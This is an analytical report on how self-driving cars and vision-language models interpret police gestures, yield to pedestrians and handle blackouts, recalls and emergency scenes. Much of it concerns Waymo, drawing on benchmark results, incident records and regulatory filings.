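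For each item, the model had to name the gesture and choose one of five responses: stop immediately, slow down or pay more attention, get help, take no action, or check with a human because the situation is unclear. The right response depends on the setting. In the benchmark's labels, an open palm calls for an immediate stop if the person is standing in a lane with moving traffic, but for no action in a living room.

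Kim and colleagues also gave the models the correct gesture in words instead of showing them the photograph. If a model chose badly because it misread the gestures, its choices should have improved substantially.

| Model or rule | Named the gesture correctly | Chose the right response from the photograph | Chose the right response when told the gesture |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.4% | 53.3% | 56.2% |
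| Qwen2.5-VL | 84.9% | 39.5% | 41.7% |
| InternVL2 | 64.2% | 46.8% | 50.0% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 50.5% | 32.4% | 35.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 45.8% | 32.9% | 33.3% |
| Most common response for each setting | – | 58.3% (no photograph used) | – |
| Most common response for each gesture | – | – | 62.5% |

GPT-4o named almost every gesture correctly but chose the right response only about half the time. A rule that ignored the photograph and always gave the most common response for the setting would have done slightly better. Telling GPT-4o the gesture could not have helped much, since it already recognised nearly all of them. LLaVA-NeXT is a better test of whether recognition is the main problem, because it misnamed more than half the gestures. Telling it the correct gesture improved its choices by only 0.4 percentage points. Kim and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is working out what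 a gesture requires in a given setting, more than recognising it.

The models also handled uncertainty badly. "Check with a human" was the right response for a quarter of the items, but only GPT-4o chose it regularly. Qwen2.5-VL chose it 16 times in 4,800, and the other three never did. Qwen2.5-VL recognised a finger held to the lips 97.8% of the time but chose the right response only 1.0% of the time, because in seven of the eight settings the right response was to check with a human. A robotaxi that did the same would act on a guess about an officer's signal when it should ask its remote staff.

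### Does the result carry over to officers?

The argument that interpretation is the main difficulty depends heavily on the benchmark's labels. The research team agreed on the correct responses among themselves and did not measure how often other people would choose them. In about 30% of its errors, GPT-4o chose to check with a human when the team wanted it to slow down or pay attention, though a cautious car would probably do both. In just under a quarter of its errors, it chose no action when it should have checked with a human, which would be harder to defend on a road.

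The comparison with the simple rule is also weaker evidence against the models than it looks. The rule uses the answer key to find the most common response for each setting, and the models did not have the key. All 100 photographs in a pair share one correct response, so the benchmark contains only 48 independent decisions. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-4o's score runs from about 40% to 66%, which includes the rule's 58.3%. GPT-4o has a higher F1 averaged over the five responses, 52.6% against 37.3%, because the rule never chooses two of them.

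A more basic problem for traffic is that none of the five responses means "go", so the benchmark cannot score whether a model obeys an officer who waves it through a red light. Its settings describe the place and what is happening there but not the person's role, so a model has no basis for treating the person in the road as an officer. In the road setting, the labeled response to a pointing finger is extra caution, but an officer who points could be ordering a turn.

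Still photographs also make the gestures easier to name. Many traffic gestures are movements, and Bossen and colleagues found that general models often misread moving gestures even at close range. They tested different models from those in SafeGesture and used very short clips, so the two studies don't contradict each other. But recognition may be a serious obstacle for general models in traffic, even though it wasn't the main one in SafeGesture.

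The models were also old. The GPT-4o version dates from August 2024, two years before the benchmark appeared, and the other four are small open models. Newer models may well choose better responses, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that training on safety labels could change the results. No research paper appears to have tested the leading models of late 2026 on officers' gestures, although a company could have done so privately.

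SafeGesture is therefore good evidence that developers can't assume a model that scores high on recognizing gestures will also respond to them correctly, but it is much weaker evidence of how often a current model would misunderstand a police officer.

### Authority, address and memory

Few of these tests go beyond reading the gesture:

| Test | Finding the person | Authority | Reading the gesture | Whether it is for this car | Action | Memory |
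|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Wiederer and colleagues | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Mahdi and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Bossen and colleagues | One person, close up | No | Yes | In two videos | No | No |
| Kim and colleagues | No | No | Yes | No | Choice of response only | No |

To test whether a driving system recognises authority, researchers would have to show it the same gesture made by an officer, a roadworker and a passer-by, and check that it responds differently where it should. Tandon and colleagues propose that perception software should estimate its confidence in the person's authority separately from its confidence in the gesture, and pass both estimates to the planner.

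This would be useful because some mistakes about authority are more dangerous than others. Stopping for a passer-by with a raised hand usually wastes a few seconds, but following a passer-by's wave through a red light could cause a crash. A car should therefore need much stronger evidence of authority to go than to stop. Li and colleagues' recogniser, however, uses one confidence threshold for all its commands.

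Telling whom a gesture addresses is difficult because officers often stop one road while releasing another. A system could read both arms perfectly and still follow the order meant for the other road. The actor gives both orders at once in two of the videos, but Bossen and colleagues scored only the instruction to the camera car and did not report those videos separately.

Researchers' labels don't record whether an earlier order still applies. CTPGesture labels an officer with lowered arms as making "no gesture", even if an order to stop is still in force. A recogniser that labels every frame correctly will then report no command, and its two-second window will soon no longer include the signal.

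Another part of the system would have to store the officer's command. Engineers could write a rule that keeps the last command until the officer gives a new one or leaves, but if the recogniser then missed the wave to proceed, the car would stay stopped. A robotaxi has failed in the opposite way on the road, moving off after it lost sight of an officer.

### Tests in which the car drives

A closed-loop test with an officer could cover both reading the gesture and acting on it. The nearest published work seems to be on pedestrians. In *HABIT*, Ramesh, Azer and Flohr (2025) transferred 4,730 recorded human movements to pedestrians in the CARLA simulator and tested three research driving models among them. These models had almost no collisions on CARLA's standard tests, but with the more realistic pedestrians they had up to 7.43 collisions per kilometre. They also braked unnecessarily in up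 to 33% of cases.

The pedestrians in HABIT cross, try to cross or stay where they are. Any gestures they make while standing idle are there for realism and don't direct the car. The results show that a driving model can do well with scripted pedestrians and badly with realistic ones, which is a reason not to rely on simulated officers with stiff, identical movements.

*GeoDrive-Bench* (2026), which tests how well models reason about driving in different regions, comes closer to the question of authority. For a US work zone with a flagger, a worker who directs traffic, the expected action includes obeying the flagger. But that answer is the same whether the flagger is stopping traffic or waving it on, so a model could give it without reading the flagger's signal.

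A better test would place a simulated officer at a junction with working lights and vary the light and the gesture separately. Only conflicting signals can show whether the car obeys the officer, because a car that ignores the officer still acts correctly when the light and gesture agree. Researchers could then repeat the conflicting cases with someone in ordinary clothes making the same gestures, with the officer signalling to another road, and with the officer's arms lowered after an order to stop. No published closed-loop test of a driving model appears to do this.

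Commercial systems may be ahead of the published research. Tandon and colleagues cite a review of first-responder protocols by the German testing company TÜV SÜD, which found that some robotaxis now respond to traffic police gestures. They don't give a success rate or say which gestures the cars can follow. Waymo's example of a vision-language model interpreting an officer's hand signals illustrates what the company wants its system to do, but doesn't show how reliably the system does it.

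## Field observation: giving way and negotiating in ordinary traffic

On public roads, a driving system has to act on what its sensors detect, and people react to what it does. Outsiders see only a small part of this, through video clips, journalists' tests and filings to regulators. Most of their reports concern Waymo's robotaxis.

### A family at the kerb

For *The Halting Problem* (2023), Barry Brown, Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen analysed 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos of self-driving cars. Enthusiasts had filmed the videos from the back seat, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (2023). The researchers studied individual sequences in depth instead of surveying the footage broadly.

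In one clip, a family of four wants to cross a residential street in the United States with no pedestrian crossing. The car slows as it approaches, and the two adults wave it on. It stops right beside them anyway for 11 seconds. The family then begins to cross, but the car starts moving again and they jump back onto the pavement. The person in the back seat rolls down the window and apologises.

Brown blames the car's inability to understand the signals people give each other in traffic. If it had responded to the wave immediately, there would have been no problem. But by the time it moved, the wave no longer applied, because a car that stands still for 11 seconds beside people who want to cross appears to be letting them go first. To avoid the misunderstanding, the system would have had to recognise the wave and also keep track of how its own stop looked to the family.

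The clip can't show why the car waited. The car's software may have missed the wave, or detected it and still treated people so close to the road as a hazard.

### Who goes next at a four-way stop

Brown has since filmed self-driving cars in the United States himself. In Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026), he says they drive up to a four-way stop, wait, and then take a very long time to decide whether to go. Sometimes they set off at the same time as another car and stop again. Human drivers treat a slight movement as a sign of what a car will do next, so a car that starts and stops appears to claim its turn and then give it up. The creeping car in the New York virtual-reality experiment confused people in much the same way.

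Hannah Pelikan, who works on the same project, spent a long period riding and filming self-driving shuttle buses. She found that their sudden stops frustrated people even when stopping was the safest action from a technical point of view. She thinks human interaction has no "time-out mode", and that a vehicle should accelerate promptly when someone makes room for it. That is good advice if the system has strong evidence that the gap is meant for it. If a pedestrian has only paused to look at a phone, moving off promptly could be dangerous.

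Some customs at these junctions conflict with the written order of turns. *Developing Socially Acceptable Autonomous Vehicles* describes piggybacking, in which a driver uses another car's turn to cross as well. The researchers considered their analysis of it useful for designing an automated vehicle. A car that expected strict turn-taking might brake for a piggybacking driver whom people would have anticipated.

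These studies are good evidence of how misunderstandings arise, but not of how often. People are more likely to upload a video when something unusual happens, and a clip rarely identifies the software version. The Copenhagen summary lists Waymo, Tesla and Cruise (then General Motors' robotaxi company) as having cars on the road, but doesn't identify whose car the family met. The footage is also at least three years old. Brown's more recent observations suggest that hesitation persisted, although the Stockholm article doesn't date his recordings or name the companies.

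### Waymo's more assertive driving

By late 2025, Waymo was trying to make its cars less hesitant. In The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025), Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, says the company wants them to be "confidently assertive". He argues that overly passive cars disrupt traffic, and that Waymo needed the change to expand in a city as busy as San Francisco. Electrive's *Waymo's driving style takes a turn towards more aggressive* (2025) reports that the cars now hesitate for less time, pass obstacles more closely and overtake more quickly.

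The video studies support Ludwick's point that passive driving can cause trouble for other people. But the changes electrive lists are likely to affect those people in different ways. A car that decides sooner at a stop sign spares other drivers some confusion, while one that passes closer to a cyclist or a parked van saves its passenger time but leaves someone else worse off. Waymo also has a commercial interest in shorter trips.

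One pedestrian told the Journal that a Waymo started accelerating as soon as he had walked past its front on a crosswalk. This surprised him, and he concluded that the company had made the cars more aggressive. Human drivers often do this too, though the California DMV tells them in its *California Driver's Handbook* to let pedestrians finish crossing safely. Wilkins objects in *Waymo Has Been Reprogramming Its Robotaxis to Drive More Aggressively* that driving more like a human weakens the safety argument for robotaxis. NPR's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025) includes reports of abrupt lane changes and illegal U-turns.

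These are individual examples, so they can't show whether the cars became more or less considerate overall. A better comparison would count how often other road users braked, hesitated or stepped back before and after the software changed. The change also doesn't show that the cars learned assertiveness from traffic, because the Journal attributes it to software updates, which could mean new rewards, new training data or different hand-written limits.

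### One step into a crosswalk

A year earlier, Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at the Washington Post, had tested whether Waymos would stop for him at a marked crosswalk near his home in San Francisco. Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop For Pedestrians In Crosswalks?* describes how he took one step off the kerb and waited. In one week, he recorded more than a dozen Waymos that failed to yield. Pixel Envy's *Waymo Cars Usually Fail to Yield to Pedestrians at a Crosswalk* quotes him as saying that this happened even when he was stuck on a small median halfway across the road, which has a 35 mph speed limit.

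Waymo replied that its cars look for signs that a pedestrian intends to cross, including forward motion, and also consider the speed and proximity of other vehicles. A Waymo car might not stop if cars in adjacent lanes aren't yielding. This has some basis in safety, because a pedestrian who walks in front of a stopped car can be hidden from a driver in the next lane. Fowler objected that California law requires cars to stop for anyone in a crosswalk.

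Fowler stepped out and then stood still, which made the test harder for a system that relies on a pedestrian's forward motion. But pedestrians have good reason to do this when they don't know whether a car will stop. If the system then classifies them as not wanting to cross, the car will drive on, and cautious people will wait longest. The state handbook tells drivers that a pedestrian who makes eye contact is ready to cross and that they should yield. Fowler looked at the cars, which a system could in principle detect from the direction of his head.

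The cars' failure rate is harder to establish. *Waymos don't stop for pedestrians* (jmason.ie, 2025) reproduces a critic's summary that puts it at 70% but doesn't give the number of attempts. If that figure and the dozen or so failures come from the same recordings, there were about 20 attempts. With 14 failures in 20, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 48% to 85%, and it would apply only to one man at one crosswalk.

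The distance at which he stepped out also matters. A car travelling at 35 mph needs about 41 metres to stop at a comfortable braking rate of 3 metres per second squared, so it must brake harder for a pedestrian who steps out 30 metres ahead. A fairer test would fix that distance and record human drivers at the same crosswalk and time of day. Waymo's remark about adjacent cars suggests that human drivers didn't always stop there either. If they stopped less often than the robotaxis did, the robotaxis would be more courteous than local traffic but still not fully compliant with the law.

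*Modeling Vehicle-Type-Specific Pedestrian Crash Avoidance Behavior in Safety-Critical Interactions (2026)* defines yielding by how the vehicle and pedestrian reacted to each other, which is a better measure than who crossed first. The vehicle yielded if it slowed while the pedestrian kept moving, and the pedestrian yielded if they slowed or stepped back while the vehicle barely braked. When an automated vehicle was travelling faster than 3.5 metres per second and the pedestrian was walking slower than 1.9 metres per second, the pedestrian yielded 73.6% of the time. When both were below those speeds, the vehicle yielded 62.2% of the time.

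Who yielded therefore depended heavily on speed. The paper also concludes that pedestrians are warier of automated vehicles than of human drivers, perhaps because they can't predict what the vehicle will do. But the paper covers near-collisions, so these shares may not apply to ordinary crossings.

### What a dark traffic light requires

On 20 December 2025, two weeks after the reports of more assertive driving, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. In that situation, the state law reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Vehicle Code* requires drivers to stop as if there were stop signs in every direction, then proceed cautiously when it is safe. If two vehicles enter from different roads at the same time, the one on the left must give way to the one on its right, unless one of the roads ends at the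 junction.

Drivers have to work out what the rule doesn't settle. On a street with several lanes in each direction, half a dozen cars may arrive within a second or two, and nobody can be sure of the order. Few of the New York participants seemed to rely on the tie-break. Drivers watch for small movements, take turns and sometimes cross alongside another car, while pedestrians look for a gap.

### How Waymo's cars came to a stop

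Waymo programs its cars to treat dark traffic signals as four-way stops, but sometimes a car first sends the company's remote staff a request to confirm that it should proceed, and waits for a reply. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment. They had worked well in smaller outages.

Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. The cars detected the first dark traffic signals at about noon and had no notable problems for several hours. At about 3 pm, Waymo began returning cars to the depot because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose well above their usual level, replies slowed, and some cars stood still at dark junctions. At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended its service and stepped up its efforts to park the cars or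 call them back.

A modest excess of requests can cause long delays. If remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute and the cars send 25, 150 requests will be waiting after half an hour, and a car that sends a new one will wait seven and a half minutes for an answer. The stationary cars also slow traffic, which can create more situations that the software classifies as uncertain.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports 42 separate incidents involving automated vehicles between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, Waymos blocked public transport vehicles, delaying one by 41 minutes. Stopped robotaxis also held up emergency crews. The agency thinks its figures are an undercount because staff put their normal duties first.

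| What was counted on 20 December | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo cars in the affected area, noon to 11 pm | 829 | Waymo |
| Dark signals that Waymo cars crossed that day | More than 7,000 | Waymo |
| Stops of two minutes or more, noon to 11 pm | 1,593 | Waymo |
| Stops that ended with someone retrieving the car | Up to 64 | SFMTA, from Waymo's figures |
| Separate incidents reported to the city, 2 pm to midnight | 42 | SFMTA |

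The county transportation authority, SFCTA, wrote that more than 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but 1,593 is the number of stops, and many cars must have stopped more than once. Waymo points out that the total includes stops caused by congestion, other drivers' behaviour and routine traffic. Even if every stop had happened at a dark signal, there would have been fewer than one long stop for every four signals crossed. The true rate must be lower, but the published figures don't show by how much.

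### Was it a failure to negotiate?

Waymo says the cars could handle the junctions but the remote staff could not handle the volume of requests. The 7,000 crossings support this. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, likewise told Fortune (2025) that it was a failure of operational management. Waymo's representatives told a city hearing in March that the company had about 70 remote assistants in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, The Voice of San Francisco reported.

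But the requests came from what Chinmay Jain, Waymo's director of product for driving behaviour, called a "cautious approach" to dark signals. A human driver who is unsure whose turn it is edges forward, looks at the others or waves one of them through. The robotaxi waited for remote staff, and nobody nearby could tell whether it was giving way, had broken down or was about to move. A few weeks of more assertive driving in normal traffic evidently did not remove this dependence.

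In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith points out that some robotaxis were blocking others. Remote staff would then have had to clear certain cars before the rest could move, which is difficult when a company handles each car's request separately. Smith also speculates that Waymo may have sorted the requests badly. For four years he has argued that the industry's definition of a minimal risk condition should set a minimum standard, so that simply stopping in a live traffic lane would not qualify.

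Waymo has since built a way to mark a whole district as blacked out, which gives its cars more context and reduces the number of requests. This presumably works because a dark signal is less likely to be a perception error when the whole district has lost power. The company has also added an alert for sudden increases in these requests. It told the city that it had increased training for its emergency hotline staff and introduced a system for prioritizing problems.

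These changes address the cause that Waymo identified and should help in another blackout, but they don't directly improve the car's judgement of whose turn it is. A car that proceeds "more decisively", as Waymo puts it, is more courteous only if it moves when other drivers expect it to. Otherwise, it would push in front of them instead of holding them up.

### Zoox, Tesla and Chinese vehicles

Waymo is hard to compare with its competitors because the available figures are not equivalent. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US insurers fund, found that Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, had 10 crashes serious enough to report to the police. The institute had mileage only for Waymo, so it couldn't calculate a rate for Zoox (*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*). Without a rate, we can't tell whether 10 crashes is a good record, and even if we could, we could learn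 little from it about how Zoox's cars give way.

The person supervising Tesla's system can press the accelerator when the car hesitates or brake when it pushes in, so other drivers may never notice that the software waited too long at a stop sign. Video filmed from outside the car therefore shows what the software and driver did together. A fair count of yielding would need to record each time the driver intervened.

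The Chinese clips in TechSpot's *Hilarious viral video shows driverless delivery vans causing chaos on Chinese streets* show vans blocking traffic and driving through wet concrete. They are no basis for judging how a robotaxi in Beijing or Wuhan responds to a merging driver, because the vans may use very different software from China's robotaxis. The filming dates are also unclear, and failing to avoid wet concrete has little to do with courtesy.

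### Why low crash rates do not measure courtesy

Waymo's safety record is much better documented than how courteously its cars drive. The insurance institute found that Waymo's cars were in 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same places. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) calls this some of the strongest evidence yet that driverless vehicles can be safer than people. At the March hearing, Waymo's first speaker opened with a similar statistic, an 88% reduction in crashes causing serious injury or worse in San Francisco.

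Crashes are too rare to reveal much about everyday yielding. The institute counted 64 police-reportable crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or one every 780,000 miles. If a robotaxi made someone wait needlessly once every ten miles, there would be about 78,000 needless waits for each such crash. Waymo could halve or double the number of needless waits without any visible effect on its crash rate.

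The two measures can also move in opposite directions. A car may avoid collisions by stopping at every sign of doubt, which delays everyone behind it, or by never giving way, which forces other people to brake. Fowler stood still while the cars drove past and the family jumped back, so neither encounter would appear in the crash statistics. Waymo's crash dashboard, which covers 170.7 million driverless miles, is strong evidence about collisions, but it does not record this behaviour.

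California's measure of stoppages comes closer, but it covers only stops of at least two minutes in which the car cannot proceed without outside help. It would exclude the 11 seconds beside the family and the 30-second standoff with a Waymo that a New York participant recalled. Most of the data are also confidential. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Waymo refused to give the number of stalled cars at a January hearing. Waymo released the total three weeks later but still claimed confidentiality over its quarterly reports. San Francisco wants the duration and location of every stop.

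Even those details would cover only the worst delays. Waymo's sensors also record the people and human-driven cars around each robotaxi. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* uses the company's public dataset to study how other drivers cut in. Researchers could use similar recordings to count how often a pedestrian steps back or a driver brakes after a robotaxi moves, then do the same for human drivers at the same junctions.

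## Incident records: police officers, emergency vehicles and closed roads

Disobeying a police officer leaves more of a record than discourtesy does. Officers write reports, and state regulators can bar a company's cars from the road. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must notify the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, and recall the vehicles. For a software fault, a recall usually means sending the cars an update.

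Waymo filed one of these recalls in November 2026 over how its robotaxis respond to people directing traffic. Recall 26E087 covers 4,488 vehicles with its fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems, apparently the whole fleet (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

### A robotaxi that stopped, then set off

The recall followed a crash on 8 May at an intersection where officers were directing traffic by hand. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* recounts the crash from Waymo's filing. The robotaxi stopped when an officer signalled it to. Cross traffic then briefly hid the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and hit a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

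AutoSpies is a second-hand source, but a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, agrees on the main point. The Waymo followed an officer's directions, and then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer.

If that is right, the car detected the officer, recognized the signal and acted on it, which is what most gesture tests measure. It then stopped following the instruction once it could no longer detect the officer, even though the instruction still applied.

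Several faults could produce this behaviour. The software may infer the officer's command from the latest images alone, without storing it. It may store the command with its record of the officer, and delete both when it loses track of the officer. Or it may keep the command but give it less weight than an apparently clear road. Keeping the command in memory for longer would fix the first two faults, but the third requires giving the command more weight. Reuters says only that Waymo's update helps the cars respond better to manual commands, which could mean either change.

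Waymo began sending out the update in mid-September and finished on 6 November. Its cars therefore drove for about four months after the crash before any received the update.

### A similar crash in Austin

NHTSA requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems, and the website Platform Aeronaut republishes the reports. One of them, Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-14977* (2026), describes a very similar crash in Austin, Texas, one morning in May 2026. Police officers were directing traffic at an intersection. A Waymo stopped, waited for cross traffic to clear and drove in. An officer had directed a passenger car to enter, and it then did so from the Waymo's right. The Waymo slowed to yield, but the two cars hit each other and both had to be towed.

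The crash report and the recall may well describe the same crash, but the documents are not enough to confirm it. The month, the officers and the order of events all match. The public version of the crash report leaves out the day and the street names and does not mention the car losing sight of an officer, and the accounts of the recall do not name a city.

The Austin report also doesn't record what the officers had signalled to the Waymo. If no officer had waved it on, the car treated a gap in the traffic as permission to go, which would be reasonable at a stop sign but not at a junction where police are directing traffic. If one officer had waved it on while another waved on the passenger car, the officers made the mistake.

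Waymo marked the crash as within the system's operational design domain, the conditions in which the developer intends it to drive. The company therefore can't treat a junction with officers in it as outside those conditions.

### Closed freeway lanes

Cones and closure signs are also instructions from an authority, since someone with authority over the road uses them in place of a person. Waymo has issued two recalls in 2026 because its cars drove past such cones and signs.

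| Dates in 2026 | What happened | Incidents | Waymo's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix | 6 | Restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes |
| 18 May | Cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area | 7 | Restricted freeway driving again, then updated the software in June |
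| 1 October to 6 November | Closed-lane incidents | 8 | Recalled the fleet in November |
| 9 November | Closed-lane incidents | 3 | Included them in the same recall |

The April and May incidents led to recall 26E035, which covered 3,871 vehicles. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says the defect may have occurred because the software failed to recognise the construction zone or because it gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. Waymo says the cars in Phoenix did not recognise the closure signs, but it considers both explanations possible for the Bay Area.

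A car could make the second mistake even with perfect perception. Suppose a lorry ahead brakes hard and the lane beyond the cones is empty. A planner that treats the closure as one penalty among many may choose the closed lane because it has the lowest total penalty. An absolute ban on closed lanes would also be wrong, because briefly entering one may be the only way to avoid a collision. But the car should then slow down and leave the lane, whereas Waymo's cars could continue at speed.

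Waymo's June update was meant to improve recognition of construction zones, rank them above other freeway hazards more often, and slow the car when it detects that it may be in one. It also improved the car's response to emergency vehicles in those zones. All the driverless vehicles had the update by 29 June.

The later incidents show that the update did not solve the problem. Waymo had 13 listed incidents in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. We can't tell from these counts whether the update helped, because the number of freeway miles may have changed a great deal. For example, CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo added freeway service in Austin in September.

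The incidents also came in clusters, with five on one day in April and seven on one day in May. Cars running the same software can make the same mistake at the same closure until somebody notices. A count of cars therefore overstates the number of separate mistakes, but one mistake can quickly put several vehicles among road workers.

Passenger Elliot Slade told CBS News that in May his Waymo sped up in a construction zone, despite signs, lights and police in the distance. Police chased the car, which eventually left the highway for a residential neighbourhood. If his account is right, the car probably hadn't recognised the closure, since recognising it would have given the system a reason to slow down.

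Waymo was still working on a remedy when it filed the November recall, 26E086, and it stopped its cars from using freeways in the meantime. It reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents. A spokesperson told Engadget that the two November recalls were "standard steps" in checking and refining the technology (*Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*).

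### The traffic break on Interstate 280

On 6 November, the day Waymo finished its hand-signal update, California Highway Patrol officers slowed traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco to clear debris. A driverless Waymo tried to pass them. Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break* describes a video, filmed from another vehicle, in which an officer steers a patrol car into the Waymo's path. According to Rivers, the Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked it.

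The Highway Patrol said that the car ultimately complied and stayed back with the traffic. This may give the software too much credit, because any system that avoids collisions would stay behind patrol cars that blocked its way. If the car had held back while it still had room to pass, that would have been better evidence of obedience.

The officers gave the instruction by the way they drove, so a better gesture recogniser would not necessarily have helped. At any instant, the software might detect only slow vehicles with space beside them, which is normally a good reason to overtake. To recognise a traffic break, it has to track the patrol cars' movements over several seconds and connect them with the officers' authority to hold traffic.

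The car most likely failed to recognise the manoeuvre. It may instead have identified the police correctly but prioritised making progress over staying behind them. The video doesn't show which explanation is right. Recordings of human driving may not help much here, because most drivers in a traffic break just follow the car in front, as they do at a junction controlled by police.

### Police tape in Phoenix

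Two weeks later, on 20 November, a Waymo entered an intersection in Phoenix where police were investigating a crash that had seriously injured two people. According to Fox 10 Phoenix's *Video shows Waymo car cross police tape in Phoenix*, the car drove through police tape and got stuck. An officer called Waymo's support staff, who guided the car out remotely.

Waymo gave the station a different account. It said the empty car had already stopped while trying to turn right when an officer strung tape from a traffic pole to the bumper of a police SUV. The tape came off the bumper and fell in front of the car, which inched forward. The officer stepped in front of the car and signalled it to stop, and it did.

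The two accounts suggest different failures. If the car drove through tape that was still up, it either didn't recognise the tape or gave it too little weight. If the tape had fallen, the car may have treated the road as open again. That would resemble the May crash, because in both cases the car would have treated an instruction as over when the visible sign of it disappeared. A person who had watched the officer put up the tape would probably realise the road was still closed.

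Both accounts could be partly true, since the car may have crossed the tape by inching forward over a fallen section. Waymo could help settle the matter by releasing the car's recordings.

Atlanta's police department warned its officers in an order that a Waymo "may not be able to recognize crime scene tape", according to Hoodline's *Atlanta cops get six page playbook for reining in Waymo robotaxis* (2026). The warning shows that the department didn't want officers to rely on tape to keep the cars out, but it is not a test result.

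### Emergency scenes and blocked ambulances

In an 8 July letter to developers of driverless systems, NHTSA (2026) said it had found "a clear pattern" of vehicles interfering with police and other first responders. Some had driven into active emergency scenes, some had blocked ambulances or firefighters, and some had failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire or traffic cones.

As the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) notes, the letter isn't a binding rule, doesn't name a company and sets no performance standard. It also gives no figures, so it records an official judgement that the problem is real without measuring its size. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers* says the agency has started developing performance standards for automated vehicles.

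According to the letter, emergency scenes are not rare "edge cases". Scenes that are rare in the recordings used for training can still be routine for a large fleet. Waymo told CBS News that it provides more than half a million trips a week, so something that happens on one trip in 100,000 would happen about five times a week.

Individual cases show more clearly what goes wrong. Tandon and colleagues' survey includes several, and CarPro's *NHTSA To Driverless Cars* (2026) relays a Reuters report about Dallas.

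| Incident | Ability that probably failed | Another possible explanation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, 2022: police stopped an automated car for driving at night without headlights. It moved forward after the officer walked away, then stopped again. | Keeping to an instruction | It was moving to a safer place to stop | Tandon and colleagues |
| Los Angeles, December 2025: a Waymo drove through a standoff in which police held a suspect at gunpoint. | Recognising the scene | It detected the police but ranked its route above keeping clear | Police1 |
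| Austin, 2026: an automated car stopped in the road near a fatal shooting and obstructed an ambulance. | Choosing the right response | It did not detect the ambulance | Tandon and colleagues |
| Dallas, May 2026: a Waymo partly blocked a route that fire engines were using to reach an apartment fire. | Choosing the right response | It had no room to pull over | CarPro |

These classifications are tentative because the sources describe what the cars did but not what their software detected. Tandon and colleagues sort the incidents by which part of the system may have failed, and attribute the Austin case to both perception and planning.

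A car should stop when an officer raises an arm, but the blocked ambulance shows that stopping is wrong when an ambulance needs the lane. Emergency workers responding to the Austin shooting, which killed three people and put 14 in hospital, had to move the car themselves. A system that recognised the ambulance would still have needed to work out where to go and whether it could get there without entering the scene.

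### A car that slowed for an officer

Some crash reports describe a better response. According to Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-13664* (2026), a Waymo approaching a green light in Los Angeles in January 2026 began to slow for a uniformed officer standing partly in the road and directing traffic. It also began to change lanes. The light turned yellow, and the car stopped before the intersection, partly in the next lane. An SUV behind it tried to pass on the left and hit it.

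This is useful evidence because the light alone gave the car no reason to slow at first. But the report doesn't specify what the officer was signalling. The car correctly followed the officer over the green light if the officer was stopping traffic, but disobeyed if the officer was waving traffic through. It may also have slowed for the officer only as it would for any pedestrian in the road.

The report's wording doesn't show whether the car's software recognised the officer at the time. Waymo supplied the description, and its staff may have identified the officer later, when they reviewed the recordings. The checkboxes show only that the automated system was driving.

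The crash also shows that obeying an officer correctly can be risky. A driver who is watching the green light may not see the officer or expect the car in front to slow down. An automated car still has to obey, but its behaviour would be easier to understand if it braked early and stayed in its lane.

Waymo's account of the Phoenix incident, in which the car stopped for an officer's signal, is weaker evidence because the officer had stepped in front of the car. The car would have had to stop even if it had not recognised the signal or the uniform.

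### What remote staff do

Remote assistants sometimes help a robotaxi at an emergency scene. Markey (2026), a US senator who investigated seven companies, explains that these assistants generally don't drive the cars. They give guidance or approval when the software classes a situation as dangerous or uncertain. For example, an assistant might confirm that a road is closed and suggest another way out.

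Waymo has about 70 remote assistants on duty for some 3,000 robotaxis, or one for every 43 cars, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). A specially trained emergency response team in the United States deals with collisions, talks to police and arranges towing. Waymo expanded the help assistants can give in freeway construction zones as part of its June recall.

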